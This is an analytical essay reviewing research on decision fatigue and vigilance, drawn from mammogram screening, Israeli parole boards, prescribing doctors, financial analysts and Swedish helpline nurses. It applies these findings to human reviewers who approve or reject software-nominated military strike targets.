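Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same shift led to more missed cancers in Norway because its readers started from a different criterion. A reader who recalls women with only minimal signs of cancer can become stricter and miss few cancers, while one who is already strict will miss more. They acknowledge that the two groups of women also differed. English women are screened every three years and Norwegian women every two, so there are more cancers to find in England. The explanation also does not fit well with the finding that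 Norwegian radiologists flagged slightly more healthy women than English readers did, although a flag in Norway led to a discussion among colleagues before any recall.

The two studies may not conflict. In the English study, the estimated odds of finding a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 cases. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. Correct detections in Norway fell by about 10% over a similar stretch, which is well within that range. The English data are therefore consistent both with no loss of detection and with a loss as large as Norway's.

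The Norwegian study had no reversed batches, and staff at some centres seem to have moved suspicious cases to the front. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their main analysis, but any milder sorting further down the list would still exaggerate the fall in detections. But they counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Both radiologists usually read in the same order, so a cancer that both overlooked late in a batch would not be counted.

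Backmann and colleagues tentatively suggest batches of 60 to 70, but the best length probably depends on the material. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports a training study in which overall accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in a batch. Each of these scans contained more images than a mammogram.

### When a small shift is costly

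How much harm a higher criterion does depends partly on how many bad cases are in the queue. Between the 10th and 200th case, the Norwegian radiologists wrongly flagged about 15 fewer healthy women per 1,000 and found 0.4 fewer cancers. That is nearly 40 women spared a false alarm for each additional cancer missed. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid, the reviewer would wrongly reject about 13 fewer valid targets but approve about four more invalid ones, a ratio of roughly three to one.

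It also depends on how many invalid nominations lie close to the criterion. Two hypothetical queues of 1,000 nominations each contain 100 invalid ones. In the first, 60 have an obvious fault, such as the wrong man's photograph, and the other 40 look exactly like valid nominations because the error is nowhere in the file. In the second, all 100 have a subtle fault, such as a phone that changed hands at an uncertain date. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's criterion rises from 1.65 to 1.80 during the session, about the same change as in Norway.

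| Faults in the queue | Criterion | Invalid nominations caught | Valid nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring or invisible | 1.65 | 61 | 45 |
| Glaring or invisible | 1.80 | 61 | 32 |
| Subtle | 1.65 | 61 | 45 |
| Subtle | 1.80 | 56 | 32 |

In these examples, the glaring faults average 4 on the scale of apparent error and the subtle ones 1.94. The shift in criterion lets through almost no additional invalid nominations in the first queue, because very few fall between the old criterion and the new one, but it lets through five more in the second. A commander watching the rejection rate would have trouble telling the two queues apart, because the rate starts at 10.6% in both and ends at 9.3% in the first and 8.8% in the second.

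### From recalls to rejections

Recalling a woman for further tests is like rejecting a nomination, because in both cases the person sees a sign that something is wrong and doesn't let the case through. A missed cancer corresponds to a false approval, and an unnecessary recall to a wrongful rejection. If rejections fell in the same proportion as the English recalls, a reviewer who rejected 10% of nominations at the start of a session would reject about 7% by the 200th. One Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each nomination, and at that pace 200 nominations take 67 minutes.

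Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reasonably treat the fall in recalls as an improvement, because unnecessary tests cause anxiety and use resources. A commander might also welcome the change, since more valid targets would get through. But a cancer that screening misses can still be found later, whereas nobody can undo a false approval after the strike. In the English study, doctors diagnosed 2,046 women from symptoms within three years of screening, and some of those cancers may have been treatable.

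The comparison with mammogram reading is closest for a reviewer who works through files at their own pace. In Mackworth's test, an observer who missed a double jump could not look again, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded by the early 1970s that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. A nomination file also remains in view, but events in live drone video do not, so an analyst watching it for signs of civilians is more like a radar operator. A file reviewer may also lose this protection if nominations arrive faster than they can read them.

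Even for a self-paced reviewer, a falling time per case is probably more worrying than it was for the English readers, because an expert may take in the essentials of a mammogram at a glance but nobody can take in the transcript of an intercepted conversation that way. A reviewer whose time per case falls from 74 seconds to 55 may be leaving pages unread. In Norway, where the median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, Backmann and colleagues attributed about 17% of the decline in correct detections to faster reading.

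Screening programmes also have more protection against one person's mistakes. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, in which the first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers, who did not know the first verdict, found another 82 but recalled 612 more women to do so. A lawyer or commander who sees that an analyst has already approved a nomination is not independent in this way and might catch fewer errors.

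English readers are unusually well trained and supervised. They must read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test, and each month their centres review the cancers that appeared between screenings, so a reader who has become too lenient has some chance of finding out. Strike reviewers rarely get such feedback, so their criterion could drift from week to week without correction. Nobody has published data that would show whether it does.

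It is also unclear whether mammogram readers drift toward the most common verdict or the easiest one, because for them the two are probably the same. In a queue of mostly valid target nominations, both tendencies would favour approval if approving takes less work. But if a faulty data feed filled the queue with invalid nominations, a reviewer drawn to the most common verdict might reject more readily as the session went on, while one drawn to the easiest would still drift toward approval.

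Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that readers have uninterrupted sessions of whatever length they choose, partly because false alarms rise again after each break. A targeting unit that wanted more caution could use the same findings to justify frequent breaks, but many of the extra rejections would be mistaken. English readers recalled about 14 more women per 1,000 at the start of a session than at the 200th case. If the best estimate of the change in detection is right, fewer than one of those 14 had a cancer that the reader would have missed later in the session. A larger share of the extra rejections should be correct in a queue where one nomination in ten is invalid, at least if the faults are visible in the file.

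## The Israeli parole study and its critics

The best-known evidence that breaks change experts' decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported that judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judge stopped to eat. The study does not establish that tiredness or hunger makes judges refuse parole, though many readers concluded this. Later work suggests that the order of cases matters much less than the original figures imply. Even if the effect is real, it could push a strike reviewer toward approval or rejection, depending on which is easier.

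### What the judges did

The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges averaged 22 years of experience, and their two boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge. About four-fifths of the cases were parole requests. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device.

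Judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Overall, the judges refused 64% of requests. Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as refusals because they left the prisoner's situation unchanged. Postponements made up nearly half of all refusals.

The fall from 65% to almost zero comes from a graph that leaves out the last 5% of the data from each session. According to the paper's supplement, a graph of only the first 80% would show a drop of about 45 points. Few sessions reached the latest positions, so the lowest figures are based on few rulings.

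The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the judge, the gravity of the crime, the time served, earlier imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. The gravity of the crime had no reliable effect on the rulings, but the prisoner's place in the session did. Board members seem not to have noticed this effect. Of 16 surveyed, 15 thought that order made no difference, and the other thought that prisoners' chances improved during a session. Strike reviewers' impressions would therefore be poor evidence that order does not affect them.

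### The tired-judge explanation

Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions drains a limited mental resource, and that drained judges fall back on the status quo of keeping the prisoner where he is. They presented this as speculation. They had no measure of how tired the judges were, and they could not separate the effects of food and rest because every break included both. As evidence that refusing is easier, they cited that refusals took less time (5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings) and that judges wrote about half as many words to explain them.

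The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for its journal, was less cautious. He wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that tired and hungry judges tend to fall back on denying parole.

The size of the effect is a reason to doubt this explanation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted the drop into standard units. When the rate of favourable rulings falls from 65% to 5%, the odds fall from 65:35 to 5:95, a ratio of about 35. The standardised difference, d, is then

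d = ln(35) × √3/π ≈ 1.96.

Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 a large effect. Laboratory studies of mental depletion have found far smaller ones. Glöckner cites a meta-analysis whose estimates run from −0.10 to 0.25 after correction for unpublished results, and a replication by 23 laboratories that found 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A d of 0.25 would lower a 65% approval rate only to about 54%. A morning of parole hearings may drain people more than a short laboratory task, so the size of the parole effect alone does not rule out depletion. But the effect is eight times as large as the highest of these estimates, so it probably has other causes as well.

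### Prisoners without lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same journal later in 2011 that weaker cases tended to come later in a session. After interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge, they concluded that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within a session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last, and lawyers chose the order of their own clients' cases.

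In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, prisoners with lawyers succeeded 35% of the time and those without lawyers 15%. If every session began with prisoners who had lawyers and ended with those who did not, the success rate would fall by 20 points without any change in the judge. That is substantial, but much less than the 65-point drop in the original study. The decline would be steeper if lawyers put their strongest clients first.

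Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, but Glöckner points out that they did not report how much of it remained. Danziger and colleagues had also surveyed 23 lawyers, who rated a case's position as one of the least important influences on the ruling. The lawyers were therefore probably not competing for early places, although they could still have put their best cases first for other reasons.

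This objection would not apply to every queue. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, for example, an electronic system set the order of the bank's loan applications. The objection would still apply to a target queue that software had ranked by importance.

### Long cases left until after the break

Glöckner's main objection concerns when judges take their breaks. A judge who never tires and decides every case on its merits might set aside about an hour for each session. Before starting a case, this judge would estimate its length, perhaps from the thickness of the file, and take the break first if the case looked too long for the time left.

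Favourable rulings take longer, so more of the cases left until after the break will be ones the judge grants. The table follows 1,000 cases that come up with five minutes left before the break, using Glöckner's figures for the shares that can still be finished in that time.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 7.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Cases in 1,000 | 360 | 640 |
| Share that still fits | 12% | 46% |
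| Heard before the break | 43 | 294 |
| Left until after the break | 317 | 346 |

Only 13% of the cases heard before the break end favourably, compared with 48% of those that open the next session, even though the judge's standards have not changed. Statisticians call this effect selective dropout, because the cases missing from the end of the session differ from those that remain. When Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, the approval rate fell much as it did in the original graph.

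The 12% and 46% depend on how much case times vary. To avoid negative times, Glöckner assumed a standard deviation of two minutes for the bell-curve version, but the real figure was about five. A second version used a more realistic, skewed distribution. In that version, about 38% of favourable and 55% of unfavourable cases would fit into the last five minutes, and 28% of the cases heard would end favourably, which is much closer to the usual 36%. The simulated decline was still steep, because dropout also affects which sessions reach the later positions. A fourteenth case enters the data only if all fourteen fit into the hour, which allows an average of 4.3 minutes each, and most cases that short are refusals.

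The simulation also requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk gave the judge the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore simulated a judge without foresight, who starts every case and stops once the time limit has passed. This change alone produced no decline.

But the decline returned, at about 15 points, when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of each session's cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and added a slight tendency for consecutive rulings to agree. Favourable rulings take longer, so the case that runs past the limit and ends the session is more often a favourable one. Dropping it lowers the approval rate in the later positions. Dropping the last cases also made the decline steeper when the judge had foresight.

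Danziger and colleagues may not have trimmed their data in this way. Sessions before the two breaks averaged about eight and eleven cases, so 5% of one session is only about half a case. The researchers may instead have pooled all the days and cut off the positions that few sessions reached, which would shorten the curve without removing favourable rulings from the remaining positions.

Glöckner estimates that break timing could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, but not for the whole drop in the original study. The simulated sessions began with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the original. The high rate at the start of the day is especially hard to explain this way, since a judge is unlikely to have held a case over from the day before.

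In a target queue, avoiding long cases before a break could produce the opposite pattern. If rejecting a nomination takes longer because the reviewer must write a reason, a reviewer with this habit will leave more of the likely rejections until after the break. The approval rate would then rise during the session even if the reviewer's standards had not changed, so an audit would have to allow for this before attributing the rise to fatigue.

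### Does a grant tire the judge more than a refusal?

If granting parole is more draining than refusing it, as the status quo explanation holds, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less willing to grant the next one than a judge who has just refused several. Danziger and colleagues did not examine this prediction. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) tested it on the original data in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* and found the reverse.

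Pooling all eight judges, Daljord and colleagues estimated that each further case in a session multiplied the odds of a favourable ruling by about 0.66, while each earlier grant in it multiplied them by about 1.43. By these estimates, a refusal reduced the next prisoner's odds by about a third, whereas a grant reduced them by only 6%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that grants use up more of the judge's mental resources. It is also the opposite of the alternation that Chen and colleagues found among asylum judges. Because Daljord and colleagues used all 1,112 rulings, the trimming of the graph cannot explain the decline they found.

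Differences between judges may explain part of the pattern. A judge whose approval rate falls more slowly than another's will have granted more requests by any point in the session and will also be more likely to grant the next. When Daljord and colleagues let each judge have a separate rate of decline, the apparent effect of earlier grants roughly halved on average. It was clearly positive for two judges, which contradicts the theory. For three it was negative, as the theory predicts, but these estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. Only one of the eight judges fitted all of the theory's predictions, and another seemed unaffected by order.

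Daljord and colleagues also assumed that cases came in random order. If the order was not random, a run of prisoners with lawyers could produce a run of grants without one decision influencing the next.

These results count against the claim that tired judges fall back on the status quo because changing it is draining, but they do not rule out fatigue. A tired judge might think less and rely more on a first impression, which, as Daljord and colleagues note, could lead to more approvals as easily as to fewer.

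### New data from the same boards

For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same setting, mainly to find out whether parole makes prisoners less likely to return to prison. To do this, they first had to measure how a prisoner's place in the session affected the ruling. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, so this was not an independent replication.

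Meier and colleagues analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% at the latest positions. By Glöckner's conversion, this drop is a d of about 0.7, roughly a third of the original effect. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because Meier and colleagues kept the last cases of each session and left out postponements.

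In the first stage of their analysis, each place later in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.0 points. At that rate, the tenth prisoner's chance was about 12 points lower than the first's. Without controls for the judge, the prisoner and the time of the hearing, the drop was 2.13 points per place.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners without lawyers tended to come later. The share of prisoners with a lawyer fell by about three percentage points per place in the order. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, so their falling share would lower the approval rate by about half a point per place, a quarter of the decline measured without controls. But the chance of parole fell in both groups, by 1.65 points per place for prisoners with lawyers and 1.25 for those without.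 The decline among prisoners without lawyers is also evidence that lawyers did not produce the whole decline by putting their best clients first.

The evidence on break timing is less clear. If judges left long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should take longer, but Meier and colleagues found no such difference. They estimated a decline of 0.90 points per place after removing the last three cases of every session, 0.94 after removing the first three, and 0.97 after removing those in the last five minutes. These figures are about a third smaller than the main estimate, as one would expect if break timing explained part of the effect, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

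The results on reoffending raise another doubt. Without controls, each later place in the session was associated with a 1.1-percentage-point higher chance of returning to prison. Meier and colleagues conclude that longer imprisonment made these people more likely to reoffend. But the same pattern would appear if prisoners heard later were higher risks for reasons missing from the data, in which case the judges would have been right to refuse them more often.

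The estimated benefit of parole is suspiciously large. Among prisoners whose ruling depended on the order, parole is estimated to have lowered the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points, although only 42% of the whole sample returned. The margin of error is so wide that a benefit of 13 points would also be consistent with the data. Meier and colleagues calculate that unmeasured differences between prisoners would need to matter more than three times as much as the measured ones to explain away their results. This is reassuring only if the measured differences are a good guide to the unmeasured ones.

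Accounts of how the cases were ordered conflict, which makes the effect of order harder to judge. Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, although late vans from the prisons could change it. Neither account matches what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews. A modest effect of order still seems more likely than none, because the decline appeared in both datasets and among prisoners without lawyers. The fall from 65% to almost zero is not a reliable measure of that effect's size.

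### Which verdict is easy?

The features that made refusal easy for a parole judge may belong to different verdicts for someone reviewing machine-nominated targets.

| What might make a verdict easy | Parole judge | Strike reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves things as they are | Refuse | Reject |
| It takes less time | Refuse | Approve, if that takes one click |
| It needs less explanation | Refuse | Approve, if only rejections need a reason |
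| It accepts someone else's proposal | Grant, if both sides have agreed | Approve |

A tired reviewer who preferred the status quo would reject more nominations, and fewer people would be killed by mistake. One who wanted less work, or who deferred to the software, would approve more. The parole data cannot show which of these features matters, because the first three all favoured refusal in the contested cases.

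There is some evidence that people become more likely to accept a suggested option as they make more decisions. Danziger and colleagues cite a study of German car buyers, who accepted the manufacturer's default option more often as they worked through a series of choices. The buyers were choosing a new car, so the default was the manufacturer's suggestion rather than an existing state of affairs. A nomination on a reviewer's screen is also a suggestion.

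The boards also handled about five cases a day in which the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had already agreed, and the judges approved every one. Danziger and colleagues left these cases out because the judge did not really have to choose between the two sides, but the cases may be the closest parallel to a reviewer who approves nearly everything the software proposes. The judges had a better reason to approve, though, because lawyers for both sides had accepted the outcome, while nobody speaks for a person whom software has nominated for attack.

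Judges could also put off a decision, and in the new data they did so more often later in a session. A strike reviewer who can send a nomination back for more intelligence can also put off a decision, and might do so more often when tired. That would delay some valid strikes, but people nominated by mistake would not be struck in the meantime. If the screen offers only approval and rejection, a reviewer who feels too tired to judge a file still has to choose one.

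A military can change which verdict takes less work, for example by requiring a written reason for approvals but not for rejections. But the direction of the effect varies even among judges. Meier and colleagues mention a study by Ori Plonsky and others in which asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant the earlier applications.

It is just as unclear how soon an effect would appear in a target queue. A parole judge who spends six minutes on each case makes ten decisions in an hour, while a strike reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination makes ten in just over three minutes. When the analysis of the original parole data included both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted refusals. But the two rose together so closely that they were hard to separate, and Meier and colleagues found that minutes since the last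 break also predicted refusals when used in place of case position. If each decision adds to fatigue, a strike reviewer might need a break within minutes, but if fatigue depends on time spent working, the reviewer could judge well over a hundred nominations before needing one.

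## Testing decision fatigue in medicine, finance and courts

The parole studies could not separate the effect of tiredness from those of hunger, case order and break timing. Other researchers have looked for decision fatigue among doctors, nurses, financial analysts and bail judges, and most report finding it. The best-designed study, of Swedish nurses on a medical helpline, found no sign of it.

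Researchers also disagree about what decision fatigue would be. On one theory, a tired reviewer has used up some mental resource and needs rest. On another, thinking takes more effort than before, but the reviewer might still do it if the stakes were high enough.

### Self-control as a resource

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in the 1990s that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called the result ego depletion. If careful decisions use the same resource, a reviewer who has weighed fifty nominations has less left for the fifty-first. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do a second demanding task.

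Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found a medium-sized ego-depletion effect (d = 0.62). The estimate fell almost to zero when another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The 23-laboratory replication that Glöckner cited, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), tested 2,141 people and found a d of 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a d of 0.06.

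Defenders of the theory replied that the 23 laboratories had not depleted anyone's self-control. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that people in the original task first crossed out every letter e in a text until this became a habit, then had to resist the habit under complicated new rules. The replication left out the step that formed the habit. *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, which used a different task in 12 laboratories, found a small effect of 0.10.

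In the latest test, *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the first task much longer. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required looking away from sudden flashes, then did another in which they sometimes had to hold back a key press. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was 0.31 to 0.35 and hardly varied between samples.

Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, thinks this should settle the matter. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the result but considers it ordinary fatigue, which leaves people able to make an effort but less willing to. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since Baumeister also writes that depleted people perform well when offered a good incentive. The original theory held that resisting a cookie for a few minutes was enough to impair self-control. Half an hour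 or more of hard mental work probably does impair it somewhat, but holding back a key press is a very different task from judging a file.

### Thinking as a cost

According to the second theory, people decide how much to find out by weighing the value of a better decision against the effort of learning more. Economists call one version of this theory rational inattention. Fatigue makes learning more effortful, so a tired person gathers less information and relies more on their prior beliefs. A tired nurse who knows that most callers with a cough can wait might ask the next one fewer questions and give the usual advice.

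In the standard model, the chance of giving verdict a when the truth about the case is s is

P(a | s) = P(a) × exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ P(b) × exp(u(b,s)/λ).

Here u(a,s) is how good verdict a is given the facts s, P(a) is how often the person gives that verdict overall, and λ is how hard it is to get information. The sum runs over all possible verdicts b. When λ is low, the verdict follows the facts. When λ is high, the exponential terms are all close to 1, and the person gives their usual verdict whatever the facts are.

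Suppose 10% of nominations are invalid and a mistake of either kind carries a loss of 1. The reviewer who follows this model catches 68% of the invalid nominations at a λ of 0.3 and 26% at 0.4. Above about 0.46, the effort of reading a file outweighs the expected benefit, and the reviewer approves everything unread. A fairly small rise in the effort of thinking could therefore end review in a queue where few nominations are invalid. In a queue of mostly invalid nominations, the same reviewer would end up rejecting everything.

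Higher stakes can offset the effort of checking. In the model, reviewers who treat a false approval as being as bad as nine wrongful rejections catch nearly all the invalid nominations even at a λ of 0.5, and wrongly reject about 2% of the valid ones. These figures are too optimistic, because the model lets reviewers gather as much information as they want, while a real file may contain no trace of the error.

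Some laboratory research supports the idea that tired people settle for less evidence. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* reports four preregistered studies in which 686 people did a demanding task and then named the ink colour of words whose meaning could interfere with the answer. Hard mental work made them less cautious, in that they gathered less evidence before answering.

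### Doctors later in the day

A 2014 American study by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as the day went on. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription is easier than persuading a patient that they don't need one. If tired doctors do whatever is easiest, they should also prescribe some drugs less often, such as statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. A doctor seeing a patient about a sore knee may not think of a statin, and has to argue for it if they do.

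Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, tested both predictions on 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian family doctors. After 15 more patients, roughly an average day, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic were 8.7% higher. The odds were 21.9% lower for statins and 25% lower for osteoporosis drugs. Results were similar in an earlier set of consultations from 2000 to 2003. The researchers had also expected more prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives), but opioid prescribing did not change. Benzodiazepine prescribing fell slightly in the main data, but not reliably in the earlier set.

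The antibiotic effect is small, adding about one prescription per hundred patients by the end of the day at the average prescribing rate of 12%. The unadjusted rate rose from 10% for the first patient to 16.6% for the fortieth, but the adjusted estimate implies a rise only to about 12%. Most of the raw increase therefore seems to reflect which patients come late and which doctors see forty people in a day. Much of the rise also came within the first ten patients, when doctors are unlikely to be exhausted.

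Differences between patients might also explain the rest. Someone who develops a fever that day may get a slot at the end of it, while someone having a routine cholesterol check may have booked a morning appointment weeks ahead. Doctors would then prescribe more antibiotics and fewer statins late in the day even if they never tired. Maier and colleagues could not check this because the data did not distinguish booked appointments from same-day visits.

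Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, studied 2,012,297 consultations by 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics between 2015 and 2019. These doctors answer to the army as well as to the patient, since each soldier they excuse from duty is one fewer for the unit. The table shows the share of consultations that ended in each decision. The antibiotic column covers only colds and similar infections.

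| Hour beginning | Sick leave | Exemption from a duty | Emergency referral | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| 12:00 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| 13:00 | 10.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 16:00 | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.8% |

The researchers conclude that tired doctors made choices that saved effort and suited the organisation. For a strike reviewer, the choice that suits the organisation will often be approval. Exemptions partly recovered after lunch, which is also consistent with a benefit from rest. But sick leave did not recover, and antibiotic prescribing, the best-known sign of decision fatigue in doctors, showed no consistent trend.

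The database had no measure of how ill the soldiers were, so the evidence for fatigue is weak. Emergency referrals peaked around noon and at the end of the afternoon, when clinics were quieter. A soldier who comes in over lunch may have a problem that cannot wait. Gutman and colleagues also had to assume that lunch fell between noon and one. Civilian doctors employed by the army showed similar trends to uniformed doctors, which makes it less likely that military loyalty explains the pattern.

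### Analysts, loan officers and bail judges

Financial forecasts are easier to check than prescriptions because the firm's results eventually show how wrong each forecast was. *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2018) examined 386,924 forecasts of company earnings from 2002 to 2015 and compared each analyst's accuracy with that of others who covered the same firm.

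The chance that an analyst would reissue an old forecast rose by 6.4 percentage points between the first and second forecast of the day, and the chance of moving toward the consensus rose by 2.3 points. Accuracy fell by only about 0.05 standard deviations between forecasts by the same analyst on the same day. The accuracy gap was more than three times as large across all analysts and days, which means much of that larger gap came from differences between analysts, or between busy days and quiet ones.

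Analysts issued an average of 1.3 forecasts on the days when they issued any, so this study is mostly about second and third decisions. Analysts also choose their own order, and Hirshleifer and colleagues could not rule out that they start with the firms they know best. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) reports that a study of 605,835 forecasts found that analysts dealt with important firms earlier in the day. A reviewer who can pick nominations from a list could also take the important ones first.

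*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* studied loan officers at a bank who could not choose the order of their cases. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, the officers were less likely to approve loans around midday than early in the working day. This matches the direction of the parole findings.

Evidence from courts outside Israel is thinner. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 284 cases heard by two judges, in which the order of cases and the length of the session affected the bail both judges set and reduced one judge's engagement with the cases. Two judges are too few to show what judges in general do. Shroff and Vamvourellis studied 39,157 arraignments, the hearings at which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and found small and inconsistent effects. Choudhury and Saravanan nevertheless count this study as evidence that decision fatigue influences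 release, while the Swedish researchers count it as evidence against decision fatigue.

### The Swedish nurses

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, to leave less room for interpretation. It is a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the new data. The team had no obvious interest in finding no effect, since two of its members, Persson and Tinghög, had earlier reported decision fatigue in surgeons, who scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation but about 20% of their last.

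People in Sweden can call a national helpline, 1177, about any medical problem. A specialist nurse asks questions and rates how urgently the caller needs to see someone, on five levels from "wait" to "immediately". Calls reach the nurses in practically random order, so a tired nurse should get the same mix of callers as a fresh one.

The researchers used an earlier set of 203,100 judgments to find two fair comparisons. The first was in the early afternoon, when nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with about half an hour and four calls for the afternoon nurses. The second used busy stretches before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, with at least five calls on each side and no more than five minutes between calls.

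Andersson and colleagues derived two predictions from rational inattention. Tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for a given type of complaint, such as chest pain. They would also give more urgent ratings, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and takes fewer questions. An earlier study of 150 helpline nurses had reported that they gave more urgent ratings the longer they had worked since their last break.

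| Prediction | Comparison | Calls | Estimated effect of fatigue | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use of the usual rating | End of shift vs start | 6,158 | Odds 7% higher (−6% to +20%) | 67 |
| More use of the usual rating | Before break vs after | 2,779 | Odds 9% lower (−23% to +6%) | 26 |
| More urgent ratings | End of shift vs start | 9,648 | 0.05 SD higher (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
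| More urgent ratings | Before break vs after | 3,794 | 0.04 SD lower (−0.10 to +0.02) | 48 |

A Bayes factor of 22 means the data are 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has an effect in the predicted direction. The researchers found no support for decision fatigue by the criteria they had set in advance. Nurses also consulted colleagues about equally often whether tired or fresh, and their calls were about the same length.

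The paper reports a final sample of 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, fewer than the 270,000 calls planned, but its results section gives 160,357 incoming calls. The tests use only the few thousand calls in the table.

The Bayes factors make the data look more decisive than they are. Their size depends on how large an effect one expects if fatigue matters. The researchers allowed for almost any effect by using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, on an urgency scale that runs from 0 to 4. An expectation that broad fits any small result badly, so "no effect" fits better by comparison. If the expected effect is instead around 0.2 standard deviations, or 50% higher odds, which is the size the study was designed to detect, the published estimates favour no effect by more than ten to one in both break comparisons, but only by about 2.4 to 1 for usual ratings at the end of a shift. For urgency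 at the end of a shift, they slightly favour fatigue, by about 1.4 to 1.

The margins of error are a better guide. They rule out an effect close in size to the one in surgeons, and they put the increase in urgency at no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. An increase that small would hardly matter on a helpline. But if a strike reviewer's criterion for rejecting nominations rose by the same amount, someone who had been catching 60% of invalid nominations would catch 56%.

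Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that decision fatigue can be defined in other ways, and that their nurses all worked for one organisation. The nurses also used software that guides them through a caller's symptoms, which might keep a tired nurse asking the right questions. The researchers didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls. The nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork, so comparing calls before and after them could miss a real benefit of rest.

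The morning nurses had usually taken lunch and one or two shorter breaks by the end of their shift, so the first comparison shows what builds up over a day with rests rather than over one unbroken session. The pace was also slow. A typical call took six or seven minutes, and the next began nearly five minutes later, including the time to write up the case. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination would have much less time to recover between decisions.

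### Why the results differ

Decision fatigue can explain almost any trend. Researchers have used it to explain increases in antibiotic prescriptions and emergency referrals, and decreases in statin prescriptions and operations. Each of these can count as the easy choice, but often only after someone has seen the data. Maier and colleagues stated their predictions beforehand, but when the one about opioids failed, they suggested that strict Australian rules had made prescribing them the exception. That may be true, but such explanations make the theory hard to refute. A targeting unit testing its reviewers for decision fatigue should decide beforehand whether it expects more approvals or fewer.

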